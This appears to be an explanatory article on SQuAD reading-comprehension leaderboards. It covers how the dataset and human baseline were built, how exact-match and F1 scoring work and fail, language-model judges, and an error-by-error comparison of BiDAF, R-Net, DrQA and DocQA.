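# Reading-comprehension leaderboards and how top-ranked systems differ in practice

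## How a reading-comprehension leaderboard works

Reading comprehension, or machine reading, is the task of answering a question from a passage supplied with it. A reading-comprehension leaderboard is a public table that ranks computer systems on this task by their average score on the same test questions. The best-known leaderboard is for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which a group at Stanford University released in 2016.

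Here, a *system* is a single trained model with fixed parameters that a team submits. A *modelling approach* is the architecture and training procedure used to produce it. One approach can produce many systems, and some approaches have several rows in Stanford's table, with different scores.

### The task and the questions

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a Wikipedia passage that begins by defining precipitation as any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and work out that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a place.

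Every answer in SQuAD is a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the passage. A system picks the span's first and last words; it doesn't write its own answer or choose from a list of options. This restriction rules out questions that call for interpretation, but a program can score spans far more easily than free-form answers.

To collect the questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. They paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers. The web form disabled copying and pasting and reminded workers to use their own words, since a question that repeats the passage's wording is easy to match to the right sentence. Other workers then highlighted at least two more answers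 to each question held back for testing. A program scores a system's output by comparing it with these human answers, called *reference answers*.

The first release had 107,785 questions. Most published comparisons use version 1.1, which has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 in a public development set and 9,533 in a test set that Stanford keeps private. The data is split by article, so no test paragraph comes from an article in the training data.

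Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a system can do well by choosing whichever span looks most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addresses this weakness with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble the answerable questions and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against whaling and, immediately afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

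A system earns full marks on such a question for abstaining and nothing for any other response. Roughly half of the development and test questions in version 2.0 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100 on the test set. The strongest system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3, closer to that program's score than to the human score of 89.5. The same architecture had reached 85.8 on version 1.1. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the closest reference answer. The leaderboard's other measure, exact match (EM), counts only answers identical to a reference answer after light clean-up. When the team checked 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions by hand, they found that 7 had an answer.

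### From a trained system to one row

A team trains its system on the public training questions and scores it on the development set. Stanford offers its official scoring script for download, so the team can do this as often as it likes.

To get an official score, a team uploads its system to CodaLab, an online platform for running and documenting computational experiments. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes a run as a packaged copy of the software environment, the code and data the program needs, and the command that starts it. The team first gets the run working on the development set. Stanford then repeats it with one change, replacing the development file with the hidden test file. The evaluation script scores the predictions, and the leaderboard lists the system with a date, name, team, two scores and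 a rank.

Systems with different scores can share a rank. In a May 2024 copy of Stanford University's leaderboard, fifteen systems share rank 26 on version 2.0, with exact-match scores from 87.8 to 88.6.

Keeping the test set secret is the main protection against inflated scores. Nobody outside Stanford can train on the test questions, look up their answers or choose a flattering subset, and nobody reports their own score. Because Stanford holds each system's program, not just a file of its answers, it can also run old systems on new questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues thought this could give a more precise estimate of a system's score and show how well the system handles other kinds of text.

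A hidden test set gives less protection against repeated attempts. Every submission returns a score, so a team that submits often enough can keep a system that scored well by chance. Organisers can reduce this risk with CodaLab's standard competition script, which lets them cap the number of submissions (its template allows five per participant in 24 hours) and displays each participant's latest result instead of the best one. The hidden test questions are also the same kind as the training questions, since they come from the same sample of Wikipedia and crowdworkers wrote them under the same instructions.

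A leaderboard row doesn't include a margin of error, the system's running time or cost, or what other text it was trained on. Many rows are labeled "ensemble", meaning that several trained models vote on each answer, but the label doesn't include the number of models. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, combined 12 training runs of one model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, combined 20. Using such an ensemble means running every model in it. It can also be unclear whether two rows are different systems. Two entries from April 2020, "BERT-base" and an anonymous "BERTBase", have identical scores to the third decimal on both measures. Presumably somebody submitted the same system twice, but the table isn't enough to confirm it.

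The leaderboard's largest omission is each system's answers. *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Stanford University's website for browsing the data, shows development-set predictions on version 1.1 for only five systems. To find out which questions any other system got wrong, a reader has to obtain the program and rerun it.

### Five systems

In *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) compared four neural networks from the leaderboard that had similar scores and public code, and added Stanford's own baseline for contrast.

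The baseline is a *logistic regression* model, a standard statistical classifier. A grammar parser first splits the sentences into phrases. The model then scores each phrase on hand-designed features, such as its length, its grammatical type and the number of words its sentence shares with the question. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set are phrases that the parser produces, so the method's maximum score is well below 100, however well the model is trained.

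The neural networks instead turn each word into a list of numbers and learn from the training questions how to use those numbers to pick the answer's first and last words. All of them use some form of *attention*, a set of learned weights that determines how much each word counts when the network processes another word.

BiDAF, the system of Seo and colleagues, applies attention between the question and the passage in both directions. It computes a similarity for each pair of passage and question words, then uses these values to find the question words that matter most to each passage word and the passage words closest to any question word. Earlier systems usually applied attention in only one direction.

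R-Net, from Wang and colleagues, adds attention within the passage. A network that processes text word by word retains little information about distant words, so it can fail to connect a candidate answer in one sentence to a clue in another. R-Net compares each passage word with all the others and adds relevant information from them to that word's representation.

Chen and colleagues at Facebook built DrQA, which the leaderboard lists as "Document Reader", to answer questions using Wikipedia. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes how it searches more than five million articles for evidence. SQuAD supplies the paragraph with each question, so DrQA skips the search stage there. Unlike the other networks, DrQA uses a few hand-built features for each passage word: whether the same word occurs in the question, what part of speech it is, whether it belongs to a name,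 and how frequent it is.

DocQA, by Clark and Gardner, appears in the table as "BiDAF + Self Attention", a name that reflects how it combines ideas from BiDAF and R-Net. It was designed to answer questions from several paragraphs at once, so it matters whether a SQuAD question makes sense without its paragraph, which a single-paragraph system can ignore. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017), Clark and Gardner estimate that 67.4% of the questions stand on their own, 22.6% need at least the article they came from, and 10% need the exact paragraph. The leaderboard doesn't test this difficulty, because every system is given the right paragraph along with the question.

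### The human baseline

At the top of each SQuAD table, above the first rank, stands a row for human performance. For version 1 the Stanford team took the second human answer to each question, treated it as if a system had produced it, and marked it against the other human answers. For version 2.0 they collected 4.8 answers per question on average and let the majority decide. The results depend a good deal on the method and on the questions:

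| Questions | What stands for "the human" | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0, development set | one crowdworker's answer | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| SQuAD 1.0, test set | one crowdworker's answer | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, leaderboard row | one crowdworker's answer | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, test set | majority of several answers | 86.8 | 89.5 |

*NewsQA* (Trischler et al., 2016), which introduced a rival dataset made from news articles, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, measured with its own method. That is about ten points below Stanford's development-set figure.

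According to the dates in Stanford University's table, the first system above the human row on version 1.1 was r-net+, an ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia, on 3 January 2018. It led only on exact match, by 82.650 to 82.304, or 33 questions out of 9,533, and was almost three points behind on F1. Another Microsoft ensemble, nlnet, passed the human F1 on 26 September 2018. On SQuAD 2.0, the first system to pass the human row was an ensemble from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology, on 20 March 2019, less than ten months after the first entries. It led on both measures, by 0.02 of a point on F1.

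The dates when systems first passed the human score depend on which human score is used. The human row for version 1.1 lists 82.3 for exact match and 91.2 for F1 and cites the 2016 paper, but that paper reports 77.0 and 86.8 on its test set. Measured against the paper's lower scores, systems in the table first passed humans in July 2017 on exact match and in November 2017 on F1.

The human score that systems overtook on SQuAD 1.1 measures how often one crowdworker, working at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, highlighted the same words as other crowdworkers. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches came from inessential words, with one person marking "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". People who disagree in that way have both understood the passage. A neural network trained on 87,599 examples learns where crowdworkers tend to begin and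 end an answer, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with comprehension. The Stanford team later wrote that the single-person method probably underestimates human accuracy. When systems passed the human score in 2018, it was good evidence that they had learned SQuAD's conventions about as well as the people who set them, but weak evidence that they could read as well as people.

### Where reading is tested now

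Scores kept rising until mid-2021. The best system on version 2.0 dates from June of that year, with an F1 of 93.2, and the best on version 1.1 dates from July, with 95.7. New entries then became less frequent. The newest row in the May 2024 copy is from September 2023, and *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, a page in the Ecosyste.ms index of software projects, lists the last change to the site's code as October 2023.

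Reading comprehension no longer has its own leaderboard. Developers now test it as one task among many when they run a general language model through a suite of benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Unlike with SQuAD, they don't train the model on the benchmark's own questions. The model gets the passage and the question in a prompt and often answers in free text, which is harder to mark than the spans used in SQuAD.

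The tests that still measure reading separately use much longer texts. LongBench v2 has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request, and requires it to respond using only the document. Other language models grade the responses. Its makers published 860 of the 1,719 items and kept the rest private, for the same reason that Stanford hid its test set. NoLiMa places the relevant sentence inside whole books and words each question to share almost no vocabulary with that sentence. SQuAD's designers had a similar aim in 2016 when they disabled copy and paste.

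## How an answer is turned into a score

Both scores on the SQuAD leaderboard come from comparing the words in the system's answer with those in the reference answers. The scoring program does not use the passage or the question.

### Exact match and F1

*Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, Stanford's code in a copy hosted by the Korean internet company Naver, cleans up the system's answer and the reference answer before comparing them. It changes capitals to lower case, then deletes punctuation, then deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and finally closes up extra spaces. An answer scores 1 for exact match if the cleaned texts are identical and 0 if they aren't.

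For F1, the program splits each cleaned text into words and counts the words that the two have in common. Word order doesn't matter, and a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Then:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0 when the system's answer shares no words with the reference answer. A system that returned a 100-word paragraph containing a one-word answer would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

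When a question has several reference answers, the program compares the system's answer with each one and keeps the highest exact-match score and the highest F1 score. It then averages each metric over all the questions, counting skipped questions as 0, and multiplies by 100.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a correct answer can lose marks. A newspaper passage mentions that Robert F. Kennedy's family had "11 kids". The question asks how many kids he had, and the reference answer is "11". Suppose a system answers "11 kids". The clean-up changes neither text, so they still differ and exact match is 0. One of the answer's two words matches the reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If another annotator had highlighted "11 kids", the same answer would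 have scored 1 on both exact match and F1.

A missing word lowers F1 as much as an extra one. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022), a course handout, gives the example of a system that answers "Einstein" when the reference is "Albert Einstein". Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) includes a wrong answer that gets the same score. Asked what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days, the system answers "rain" when the reference is "infrequent rain".

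The clean-up has side effects. It turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which has no word in common with "Napoleon", so the answer scores 0 on both measures. It also deletes decimal points, so "1.4" and "14" count as an exact match.

Scores also depend on how many reference answers each question has. Bulian and colleagues found that BiDAF's F1 on the SQuAD development set was 73.3 with a single reference per question and 80.8 with all the available references, about three per question. Two much stronger systems gained nearly the same amount, so the extra references hardly affected the ranking, but it is risky to compare F1 scores across datasets with different numbers of references. The type of answer matters as well. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, F1 was 93.9 for dates and 82.4 for verb phrases, probably because it is easier to tell where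 a date begins and ends.

### When the order depends on the measure

Wadhwa and colleagues trained the five systems described earlier and scored them on the 10,570 development questions. They also split each passage into sentences and counted how often a system's answer came from the correct sentence.

| System | EM | F1 | Right sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 71.60 | 80.78 | 93.77 |
| R-Net | 70.12 | 78.94 | 92.37 |
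| BiDAF | 67.67 | 77.31 | 91.05 |
| DrQA | 66.00 | 76.28 | 92.40 |
| Logistic regression | 40.14 | 50.98 | 83.30 |

DrQA comes last of the four neural networks on both of the leaderboard's measures, but second at finding the sentence that contains the answer. It finds that sentence for only about three more questions than R-Net, but about 143 more than BiDAF. It then picks the wrong words more often than BiDAF does. Wadhwa and colleagues think this is probably because DrQA was built to search for evidence across Wikipedia. Someone who wants to point readers to the relevant line of a document might therefore prefer DrQA, while someone who copies answers straight into a database would prefer BiDAF.

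The last column also shows that, for all five systems, roughly three-quarters of the exact-match errors fall inside the right sentence. DocQA, for example, misses the exact answer on 28.4% of questions but misses the sentence on only 6.2%. Many of the errors inside the right sentence are real mistakes, but others are correct answers with a word too many or too few.

Exact match and F1 can also rank systems differently. *Bend but Don't Break* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019) tested four systems on several datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two passages. On HotpotQA, CSM, which writes its answer word by word, led on exact match by 48.1 to 44.2. A system that selects a span using BERT, a language model from Google, led on F1 by 56.8 to 50.6, because its inexact answers had an average F1 of about 23, compared with about 5 for CSM's. Which system is better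 depends on whether partly correct answers are useful.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Pugaliya and colleagues also estimated how often correct answers are scored as wrong. For each combination of four systems and four datasets, a person read 100 answers that had been scored as completely wrong. One of these, "5 years", correctly answered a question about the usual length of a car loan, but the reference answer was "60-month".

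They summarise the result as over 10% of a model's errors, but the share was above 10% in only seven of the sixteen combinations. On SQuAD it ranged from 3% to 11%. The highest figure, 40%, was for BERT on MS MARCO, a dataset of real search queries, many of which have more acceptable answers than anyone could list. On every dataset, the top-scoring system had the largest share (on MS MARCO, it was top by one of two measures). Samples of 100 with a single reader are too small to settle the point, but the pattern makes sense because a better system makes fewer real mistakes, so wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of its counted errors.

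These figures leave out answers like "11 kids", which share words with the reference. Bulian and colleagues at Google included such answers. They took three systems' predictions on the SQuAD 1.1 development set and had raters judge every answer that wasn't an exact match. Raters accepted an answer if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. Two raters of the same answer agreed 92% of the time.

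| System | Leaderboard rank at the time | EM | F1 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | 1 | 89.76 | 94.99 | 96.76 |
| XLNet | 2 | 88.60 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| BiDAF | 52 | 71.62 | 80.79 | 83.25 |

(BiDAF scores higher here than in the previous table, presumably because this is a different trained copy.)

By these numbers, raters accepted about 70% of the answers that exact match marked wrong for Luke and XLNet, and about 41% of BiDAF's. Counting those answers as correct leaves the three systems in the same order but shrinks Luke's lead over XLNet from 1.16 points to 0.09, or about ten questions in 10,570. BiDAF is still worse than both, but Luke's exact-match lead over XLNet came largely from how the answers were phrased.

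F1 corrects only part of this. Raters found many fully acceptable answers at every F1 level above zero, so the score is not a reliable measure of how correct an answer is. They accepted "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" where the reference was "a computer" (F1 of 0.25), but rejected "June" where the reference was "every June" (F1 of 0.66).

### Scoring by meaning

A neural network can instead compare what the two answers mean. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) join the two answers with a separator and feed them to a language model trained on pairs of texts with human similarity ratings, which returns a similarity score. In one example, a question about plant species in the Amazon, the reference is "40,000" and the system's answer is "tens of thousands". Exact match and F1 are both 0, the similarity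 score is 0.55, and the human rating is 0.50. Another version encodes each answer separately, so that an evaluator can store the reference encodings and reuse them. This can almost halve the running time, but this version agreed less well with human ratings on most of their comparisons.

Risch and colleagues tested the method on 942 pairs of human answers to SQuAD questions. When the two answers shared some words, the similarity score had a correlation of 0.75 with human judgment, compared with 0.60 for F1. When they shared none, F1 was always 0 and could not distinguish between these pairs, while the similarity score had a correlation of 0.56. However, both answers in each pair came from people who had read the same passage. On a different dataset with real system output, the correlation for answers with no shared words was only 0.31.

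Whether two answers are interchangeable can depend on the question, so similarity isn't quite the right thing to measure either. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question was what type of teachers are retiring, but not if it was who is retiring. Bulian and colleagues therefore trained a BERT model, called BEM (BERT matching), on 9,090 human judgments to predict whether a rater would accept an answer, given the question and the two answers. On held-out examples, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for F1 with a threshold of 0.5 and 82.9% for F1 with the threshold that worked best on the training data. Adding the passage to BEM's input made it slightly less accurate, perhaps because only 2% or 3% of the examples required the passage.

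BEM still overstated the gap at the top of the leaderboard, scoring Luke at 97.03 and XLNet at 96.00 where the raters had found almost no difference. A measure can match human ratings on nine answers out of ten and still get the gap between two systems wrong, because its errors may affect one system more than the other. Bulian and colleagues also warn that BEM, which was trained on extracted spans, tends to accept extra detail in generated answers, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even when the passage doesn't support it.

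### Language models as judges

A general language model can grade answers without special training. The evaluator gives it a prompt containing the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and asks whether the system's answer is correct.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, re-marked four reading-comprehension datasets in this way, with about 1,000 questions from each. Eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered the questions, and three others acted as judges. On one dataset, Quoref, where a reader has to work out whom a pronoun or description refers to, the results were:

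| Model answering | EM | Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.2 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 45.5 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 33.7 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.9 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2 | 57.9 | 80.5 |

This time the order changes a good deal. Mixtral is seventh of eight by exact match but third according to both judges. The results differ from those on SQuAD because leaderboard systems had learned SQuAD's clipped style in training, whereas these models often replied in sentences, such as "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" where the reference was "2". Exact match therefore largely measures how briefly models like these answer.

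To check the judges, Ho and colleagues marked 1,288 of the answers themselves, with one person per answer. The correlation with these human marks was 0.85 for the Qwen judge, 0.75 for Llama, 0.65 for a small Mistral model, 0.40 for F1 with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.22 for exact match. The figure for exact match is probably too low. Llama 3.1 70B has no exact matches in the human-marked sample, although it matched on 61% of the Quoref questions and 34% of those in another of the datasets. That would be very unlikely in a random sample, and a shortage of exact matches would lower the measure's correlation with the human marks.

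The new ranking isn't entirely reliable either. Mixtral climbed the most, but its answers are also where the Qwen judge agreed least with people (0.72). Mistral 7B's answers scored 57.9 with one judge and 80.5 with the other, a difference large enough to move the model from last place to sixth.

The judges were most reliable on numbers and least reliable on occupations, where the correlation fell to 0.35. In one example, a model was asked what profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The Qwen judge accepted this answer, but the human marker didn't.

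Ho and colleagues also looked for self-preference by counting the cases where a model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. This happened with less than 1% of the inexact answers for three of the four models they tested, and with 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that there is no self-preference bias. The 5.8% may only mean that a small model judges everyone's answers carelessly, which this count can't distinguish from favouritism.

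More recent judges do better, at least when they have a reference answer to compare with. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers and ranked four leading models, including itself, in the same order as they did. It scored its own answers 2.0 points too high and the other models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points too high. That difference did not change the order here, but it would be enough to decide a close contest. Judges can also be too strict. *ListQA* (2026), which tests answers in the form of lists, reports that its judge agreed with humans on 92.8% of individual items and scored each of three models slightly lower than they did.

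Without a reference answer, the choice of judge matters far more. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares nine systems through head-to-head contests, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The best two of five judges each ordered about 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from human voters. The worst ordered about 15 differently, which is close to random. A majority vote of all five was no better than the best judge alone.

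*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested whether judges mark by the reference answer by replacing it with a different one. When the new reference contradicted what a judge had learned in training, the judge tended to follow its training. When the new reference agreed with that training, the problem almost disappeared. A reading test is supposed to reward answers that come from the passage, even if the passage is out of date, fictional or wrong, but such a judge is least dependable in those cases.

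### The case for string matching

String matching takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. This consistency matters for a table like Stanford's, which lists systems submitted over several years. If a model judges the answers instead, the company that provides it can change or withdraw it, and old scores would then no longer be comparable with new ones. Exact match and F1 don't have this problem, provided that everyone runs the same code.

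Anyone can also read the rules and find their flaws. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, used SQuAD's clean-up and found that it deletes the "A" from "vitamin A", so exact match treats "vitamin A" and "vitamin" as the same answer. A standalone "a" occurs in 67 of the dataset's 911 reference answers. Removing the deletion step from the program fixes this, whereas there is no comparable fix for a judge that is too lenient about job titles.

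When answers are short, string matching may be good enough for ranking systems, as opposed to marking single answers. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, compares string-based measures and language-model judges with human marks. The judges were better at marking individual answers. But on questions about text, most measures, including simple string-based ones, gave system scores that correlated very highly with the human scores, probably because many answers were names. In *ReCoQA* (2026), on questions about property listings, scores from a judge and exact match differed by at most about 0.3 points and ranked four models in the same order. The judge had rejected correct lists because the items were in reverse order and accepted a list where the question asked for a count, and exact match remained the preferred measure.

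Evaluators can also reduce the damage by controlling the form of the answer. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, tells models to put the final answer between tags and then applies a separate rule to each type of answer. A number passes if it is within 5% of the reference, and the clean-up keeps decimal points and percent signs. The main accuracy score does not use a language model. Unmodified SQuAD scoring is still in use. For example, *BOS Summary* (2026) reports exact match and F1 for QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation.

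The two methods are also easy to combine. To reduce judging, Ho and colleagues accept every exact match automatically and send only the remaining answers to the judge. With the Qwen judge, seven of their eight models scored within a point of what they scored when every answer was judged. The eighth, Mixtral, differed by up to 2.4 points.

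## Four SQuAD systems compared error by error

A leaderboard reduces each system to an average, whatever the scoring method, and two systems can reach the same average by failing on different questions. Stanford's table doesn't show these differences because it omits the systems' answers. Wadhwa and colleagues could look for them because they had retrained the four neural networks from public code and had every system's answers to the 10,570 development questions.

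The exact-match scores given earlier, from 71.60 for DocQA down to 40.14 for logistic regression, are for these copies, and the copy of DrQA scores lower than its developers reported. In this comparison, an "error" is any answer that isn't an exact match, such as "11 kids" where the reference is "11".

### Errors by length

The systems may differ in how much text they can handle. Wadhwa and colleagues grouped the questions by the length of the passage, the question and the reference answer, and computed each system's error rate in every group.

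Surprisingly, error rates were not much higher on long passages and followed no steady pattern with length. DocQA did best on short passages, while BiDAF and R-Net did better on long ones. One would expect DocQA to have its advantage on long passages, because Clark and Gardner built it for documents of several paragraphs.

As questions got longer, the error rates of BiDAF, DrQA and DocQA first fell and then rose. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a very short question gives too little information to pick out the answer, while a long one has more complicated grammar. R-Net's error rate varied irregularly, which they found difficult to explain. Few questions are longer than 30 words, so the error rates above that length are unreliable.

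Answer length had a clearer effect. Errors became more frequent as the reference answer grew to about seven words, then slightly less frequent, perhaps because the longest answers are nearly whole sentences. Part of the rise probably comes from exact match, which requires a system to get both ends of the span right. Annotators also disagree more about the boundaries of a phrase than about a date. The systems largely share this pattern, so it is more useful for understanding SQuAD than for choosing a system.

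### How far the errors overlap

Wadhwa and colleagues also counted the error overlap of each pair of systems, meaning the share of all questions that both get wrong. For BiDAF and DrQA it is 22.56%. BiDAF misses 32.33% of the questions in total and DrQA misses 34.00%, and these three figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | DrQA right | DrQA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF right | 5,943 (56.23%) | 1,209 (11.44%) |
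| BiDAF wrong | 1,033 (9.77%) | 2,385 (22.56%) |

BiDAF and DrQA differ on 2,242 questions (21.2%), where one is right and the other is wrong. DrQA misses 1,209 questions that BiDAF gets right, and gets right 1,033 that BiDAF misses. Most of these differences cancel out in the averages, leaving DrQA behind by 176 questions, or 1.67 points. Whether a gap that small could be due to chance is a separate question. Someone whose questions resembled those 1,033 would be better off with DrQA, despite its lower rank.

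If the two systems' errors were independent, they would overlap on about 11% of questions (0.3233 × 0.3400). If DrQA missed every question that BiDAF missed, the overlap would be 32.33%. The actual figure is about halfway between. DrQA misses 70% of the questions that BiDAF misses and 17% of those that BiDAF answers correctly. Many questions are hard for both systems, but each system also makes many errors that the other doesn't.

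The raw overlap is awkward to compare across pairs, because it depends on how many errors each system makes. Logistic regression shares more errors with BiDAF (26.58%) than any two of the neural networks share with each other, simply because it is wrong on 60% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a correction called *error consistency*, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the share of questions on which two systems are both right or both wrong:

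- observed agreement = share both right + share both wrong
- expected agreement = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)
- error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means that the systems agree as often as two independent systems with the same accuracies would, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. BiDAF and DrQA agree on 78.8% of the questions. Chance would give 55.7%, so their error consistency is 23.1 ÷ 44.3, or 0.52. Applying the formula to all six pairs of neural networks gives:

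| Pair | Both wrong (%) | Expected if independent (%) | Exactly one wrong (%) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, DrQA | 22.56 | 10.99 | 21.21 | 0.52 |
| DocQA, DrQA | 20.95 | 9.66 | 20.50 | 0.52 |
| R-Net, DrQA | 22.06 | 10.16 | 19.76 | 0.55 |
| BiDAF, DocQA | 21.22 | 9.18 | 18.29 | 0.57 |
| BiDAF, R-Net | 21.97 | 9.66 | 18.27 | 0.57 |
| R-Net, DocQA | 21.35 | 8.49 | 15.58 | 0.62 |

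The three pairs that include DrQA have the lowest values. This fits Wadhwa and colleagues' explanation for the small raw overlap between DocQA and DrQA, that the two represent words with very different features. R-Net and DocQA, which both compare the passage with itself, are the most alike. But with only six pairs and one trained copy of each network, the pattern is only suggestive.

For BiDAF and logistic regression, the formula gives 0.27. The highest value this pair could reach is about 0.49, because two systems with very different accuracies can't succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

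### The questions that defeat every system

All five systems are wrong on the same 13.68% of the questions, about 1,446 in total. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one system gave one would therefore raise exact match to 86.32, almost 15 points above DocQA alone. If the systems' errors were independent, all five would miss only about 59 questions, and the maximum exact match would be above 99.

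One of the 1,446 questions asks for "one of the largest music schools in Europe". The passage lists Warsaw's universities in one very long sentence, and the correct answer is the Fryderyk Chopin University of Music. Wadhwa and colleagues think the question is hard because the passage names so many institutions of the same kind and because the question rewords one fragment of a complicated sentence. Their explanation is plausible, although a person could probably find the answer from the word "Music" alone.

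The ceiling of 86.32 is generous, since it is higher than the 80.3 that one crowdworker scored on the same development set. It assumes a perfect chooser, which would have to know the answer already. That is closer to giving a student five attempts at every question than to any system somebody could build. Even logistic regression, the weakest system, raises the ceiling. It gets about 508 questions right that DocQA gets wrong, but it is hard to tell which ones without the reference answers.

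The ceiling also has to be counted directly, because the overlaps between pairs of systems don't determine it. Suppose three systems answer four questions. If system A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 2 and 3, at least one system answers each question correctly, so a perfect chooser scores 100%. If C instead misses 1 and 4, all three systems miss question 1 and the ceiling is 75%. In both cases, every system scores 50% and every pair shares exactly one error.

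Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result for three or more systems, then measures how much of the gap between the best system and the ceiling a realistic chooser can close. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 language models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. A program that learned to choose a model from the wording of the question closed about 9% of that gap, with a margin of error that included zero. Two other, more elaborate programs did worse than always using the best model. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose, it picked the same model every time. The wording of a question evidently does little to predict which model will answer it correctly. A high ceiling is therefore evidence that systems fail on different questions, but only weak evidence that combining them will help.

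### Kinds of mistakes

To find out what goes wrong, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 100 errors from each system and sorted them by hand. Their categories fall into two groups. In boundary errors the system finds roughly the right words but starts or stops in the wrong place. In inference errors it misunderstands the question or the passage. The categories are easiest to grasp from their examples:

| Category | The question asks | System's answer | What is wrong |
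|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: too long | how Lutherans in a survey felt about Jews | a span that begins "15-65 found that" | it starts with the ages of the respondents |
| Boundary: too short | which conditions a prescription for a controlled substance must meet | "issued for a legitimate medical purpose" | it leaves out the conditions about the doctor |
| Boundary: soft correct | what a network installed in 1999 | "OC-48c (2.5 Gbit/s) IP links" | nothing, but the wording differs from the reference |
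| Inference: several sentences | which type of network X.25 uses | "protocol suite" | the name of the type is in an earlier sentence |
| Inference: paraphrase | whether authorities ever charged anyone with importing Canadian drugs for personal use | "has ever been charged by authorities" | the passage reports no known case |
| Inference: same type of entity | for a luxury division of Toyota | "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti" | only Lexus belongs to Toyota |
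| Inference: world knowledge | which "public entity of learning" is a target of civil disobedience | "governmental" | a reader has to know that universities are places of learning |
| Inference: missing inference | which T cells kill infected cells | "sub-group" | the passage names killer T cells |

BiDAF made many boundary errors, and paraphrases accounted for almost 15% of its sample. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that a better output layer (the part that picks the answer's first and last words) or tidying the answer afterwards might improve BiDAF. R-Net made fewer boundary errors, and in those its answers were more often too short than too long. Missing inference made up almost 20% of R-Net's errors.

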